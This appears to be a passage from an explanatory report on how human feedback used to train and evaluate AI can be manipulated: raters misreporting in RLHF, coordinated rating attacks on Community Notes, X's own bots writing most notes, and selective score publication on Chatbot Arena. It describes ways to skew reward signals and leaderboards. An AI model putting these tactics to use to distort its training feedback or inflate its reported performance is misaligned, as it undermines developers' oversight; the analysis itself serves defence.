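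Even a rater acting alone can sometimes gain by misreporting. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two raters and a rule that picks the answer with the highest total reported value. The first rater values answer A at 0.5 and B at 0.75. The second values A at 0.5 and B at 0. If both are honest, A wins by 1 to 0.75. If the first rater pretends that A is worthless, B wins by 0.75 to 0.5. The first rater then gains 0.25 and the second loses 0.5.

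Rankings can create the same incentive. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* points out that raters who understand the Borda count, which ordinary reward fitting resembles, may have reason to misreport. Suppose three raters rank the answers A-B-C and two rank them B-C-A. With two points for first place and one for second, B beats A 7 to 6. If the first three raters move B to last place, A wins with 6 points to C's 5 and B's 4.

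A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that neither MaxMin-RLHF nor Zhong and colleagues' method for combining several parties' rewards is strategyproof. Under the second method, one strategic rater can, in the worst case, make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group.

However, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters and no further assumptions, a strategyproof method, meaning one where no rater can gain by lying, can guarantee at most 1/k of the best achievable average value, or a tenth with ten raters. The proof uses a classic result in voting theory that a rule that never rewards lying must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Following one rater fails when the other nine want the opposite, and choosing between two fixed answers fails when both are useless.

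This is a worst case, and stronger assumptions allow a compromise based on the median. Suppose five raters want answers of 50, 60, 100, 120 and 200 words. The average is 106, but the last rater can raise it to 266 by asking for 1,000 words. The median stays at 100. Kleine Buening and colleagues take the median of the raters' estimated preferences separately for each feature of an answer, then choose a policy cautiously to allow for errors in the estimates. Raters can gain less by lying as each supplies more comparisons, and if the number of raters also grows, the result approaches the best average. The proof applies when rewards are weighted sums of known features and the model can combine those features freely.

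The median protects against exaggeration by ignoring how strongly people feel, but this can let a majority capture the signal. If 70% of raters want more of some feature and 30% want less, the median rater belongs to the majority, even if the minority has much more at stake.

Wojtowicz and colleagues find that ordinary RLHF can come close to being strategyproof, meaning that nobody has a reason to lie, if raters can lie about which answer they prefer but not about how strongly they prefer it. In that setting, RLHF approaches a rule that settles each issue separately. Developers therefore face a trade-off, because a rating form that records how strongly people prefer an answer also lets them exaggerate. None of these proofs shows how often real raters misreport their preferences.

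### Giving more weight to raters with a good record

A platform could try to limit bad ratings by trusting some people more than others. In September 2022, Community Notes began scoring raters on how often they agreed with a note's final status. New contributors need a minimum score before they can write notes, and writers lose that ability if raters reject at least three of their last five notes. Writers with a good record can qualify as top writers, who get priority in the notifications that ask contributors to rate notes. According to Miller and colleagues, only 3.5% of the people who wrote notes in June 2026 qualified.

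Alimohammadi and colleagues argue that scoring people by agreement teaches them to predict the outcome instead of giving their own opinion. In their model, a person's rating is

rating = w · own opinion + (1 − w) · expected outcome

where w is the weight on honesty. Someone who privately rates a note 0.2, expects an outcome of 0.8 and has a w of 0.6 will report 0.44. The researchers assume that w is lower on controversial notes, where raters have more reason to worry about disagreeing.

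After 1 October 2022, the share of raters on the smaller side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 people who were active before and after that date, the correlation between their ratings and how well a note matched their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Raters on the smaller side also gave a smaller share of their ratings to controversial notes, by 7.5 percentage points relative to everyone else.

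These changes fit the theory but don't prove it. X relaxed its definition of a helpful note at about the same time, and Elon Musk bought the company that October, which may have changed who took part. A weaker link between viewpoint and rating could also mean that people had become fairer to notes from the other side.

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting raters by how predictable they are instead of how often they agree with the outcome. Their method fits the usual model, measures how far each person's ratings are from the model's predictions, and gives more weight to people whose ratings are closer. A rater who consistently dissents can therefore keep full influence. On data from 2023 and 2024, the method reduced the average error in predicting the next week's ratings by 5.7%.

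Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, object that this approach would reward partisans who approve every note from one side and people who mark everything Helpful, because both are highly predictable. A thoughtful moderate is harder to predict and would lose influence. Goyal et al. calculated such weights from real Community Notes data and found that they rose sharply with the extremity of a rater's viewpoint.

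Their alternative adds one number per rater, q_u, to the scoring formula:

r̂_un = μ + i_u + q_u · i_n + f_u · f_n

q_u measures how strongly a rater's ratings follow a note's estimated quality, i_n, after the model has accounted for leniency and viewpoint. Raters with a higher q_u have more influence on the quality estimates. The differences are modest for most raters. Nine in ten have at least 0.79 times the standard influence, and one in a hundred has less than 0.48 times.

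Goyal and colleagues tested the method on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. For notes that eventually attracted at least 200 ratings, it needed 26–40% fewer ratings to match the standard model's accuracy. They measured accuracy by how close each model's early estimates were to its own later ones, so a method that settled quickly on a wrong answer could score well. A simulation with known note quality partly addresses this problem. With 30% bad raters, the method's error was 0.143, compared with 0.194 for the standard model.

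The researchers also simulated attacks by 100 groups of 10 to 80 real raters, with every member giving zeros to highly rated notes from the opposing side. The new method reduced the squared change in the targeted notes' scores by 8–39%, which means the scores moved only about 4–22% less, so the attacks still had most of their effect. One reason may be that the attackers already had good records. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that a patient group could build such records deliberately.

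### When expertise weights help and when they entrench insiders

Giving more weight to better raters is easy to defend on questions of fact. If raters judge a yes-or-no question independently and each is right with a known probability p, the most accurate rule weights each vote by log(p/(1 − p)). Someone who is right 90% of the time counts about five times as much as someone who is right 60% of the time. But the platform has to learn p from questions whose answers it knows without relying on the raters, such as claims that official records have since settled.

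Community Notes has no such answer key, and both proposals estimate a rater's reliability from the ratings themselves. The religious minority described earlier is spread evenly across left and right and objects to notes about its customs. The viewpoint factor can't explain those objections, so the method from Goyal and colleagues would treat the group's members as insensitive to quality and reduce their influence, making their next objection count for even less.

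Goyal and colleagues reply that the viewpoint term accounts for ideological disagreement, and that an expert who spots a flaw will regain influence once other raters recognise it. That is reasonable for a miscalculated statistic, which others can check. It is less reassuring when the disagreement lies outside the main political divide and other people are never persuaded.

Removing unreliable raters can change the result substantially. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that dropping highly inconsistent annotators from two RLHF datasets reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by more than 13 points out of 100. Inconsistent answers may not express real preferences, which is a good case for removing some of them. But the inconsistent answers in these datasets leaned in one direction, so whoever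 sets the cut-off also influences what the model treats as harmful.

### When the platform writes the notes

X's engineers revealed in autumn 2026 that the company ran the bots behind most published notes. DiResta (2026) reports in *X handed fact-checking to the crowd. Then it became the crowd* that six accounts powered by X's Community Writer wrote more than 90% of all notes by AI writers in September. They also wrote 55% of all notes rated Helpful, a total that includes notes by people.

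Miller and colleagues reply that the Community Writer gets no special treatment. It runs separately from the company's internal infrastructure and uses the same public interface as other AI writers, under the same rules. Human raters still decide which notes the public sees.

DiResta accepts that human raters remain a filter, but argues that X has advantages in access and scale. X's engineers can use Grok and posts on X, a common source for notes, for free, while outsiders have to pay. In June, the Community Writer produced about 240,000 drafts and about 3,600 Helpful notes, or roughly 67 drafts per Helpful note. Better notes don't fully explain its dominance, since about 9% of its notes become Helpful, which is similar to the rate for other leading bots and lower than the rate for some of the most prolific human writers.

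Rules that apply equally to everyone can also favour established writers. A new AI writer can see only the smallest feed, which has about 430 posts a day, typically ten hours old. The largest feed has about 24,000 a day, typically three hours old. A writer needs a good hit rate to use it, and at least 100 more Helpful notes than Not Helpful ones over the previous 90 days. Any outsider can qualify in principle, but until then will usually see posts later than established writers do.

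Raters can reject notes written by X's bots, but they have no vote on which subjects the bots focus on. If the bots avoided posts by X's advertisers, for example, every published note could still have won cross-group endorsement. No published evidence suggests that X does this, and other people are free to write notes on those posts.

X also has an advantage in training. It bans outsiders from using its content to train foundation or frontier models, but it could itself train CN Grok on community feedback. The wording that Miller and colleagues give doesn't make clear whether the ban covers the rating files that anyone can download from X. If it does, only X can use the community's feedback to train a large model.

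A similar issue arose in a 2025 dispute over Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta had privately tested 27 model variants on the site before releasing Llama 4, and that a few companies could choose which scores to publish. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%.

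Publishing only the best of several scores inflates the result even if every vote is honest. If 27 variants are equally good and each measured score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. Access to more votes also helps a company tune its models to the voters' tastes. The site's operators denied that the system was unfair, saying that any company could submit models for testing. Some of the critics worked for Cohere, which also competes on the leaderboard.

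### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | Works best against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Open data and code | Hidden changes to the scoring | Doesn't show who runs an account or why |
| Identity checks | One person with many accounts | Real people can still coordinate |
| Influence caps | Very active raters | Fewer ratings, or more influence for unreliable raters |
| Random panels | Organised volunteers | Cost, refusals and control over the draw |
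| Outside audits | Abuse by the owner | The owner may control access to the evidence |

Open data made most of the findings about Community Notes possible. Researchers could rerun the algorithm without the most active raters, and Indicator could find five accounts with matching behaviour. Public data also showed that a few bots wrote many of the notes, but X's engineers made clear who ran them only much later. Indicator's public tracker of AI notes also depends on data from X, which Indicator says sometimes pauses without explanation.

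X already requires raters to have a verified phone number and an account at least six months old. Such checks make fake accounts more expensive, but they wouldn't have stopped five real people from coordinating. Stricter checks could also deter people who need anonymity, such as critics of a government. A platform could also limit new accounts' influence. Goyal and colleagues start everyone at the standard weight, but note that a platform could make raters earn their influence instead. That would resist manipulation better, but it would also slow decisions and give established raters more power.

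Nudo and colleagues suggest capping how much each person can rate or giving less weight to very active people. Since a fifth of the raters supply four-fifths of the ratings, halving their activity would remove 40% of all ratings from a system that already has too few. Capping each person's influence in training would do less harm, because a developer can keep every rating and still stop one person from counting a thousand times.

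Choosing raters at random deals with organised volunteers more directly. Suppose 500 of a platform's 100,000 users coordinate. If all 500 rate a particular note and each of the other users has a 0.1% chance of doing so, the group supplies about 83% of the ratings. On a randomly drawn panel of 100 people, the group would hold half a seat on average, with about a one in 6,000 chance of holding five or more. Panel members would still need pay or some other reason to take part, since otherwise the most motivated people would again be the most likely to accept. A panel would also be too slow to judge every note, so a platform could have it rate a random sample and compare its verdicts with those of the volunteers. This would also provide an independent test of the reward model.

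An outside auditor could check whether the platform draws its panels fairly, applies its quotas equally and avoids certain subjects. To audit a model trained on the ratings, they would also need to know the reward formula, the weight given to each rater and which examples the developer removed. Miller and colleagues disclose none of these for CN Grok.
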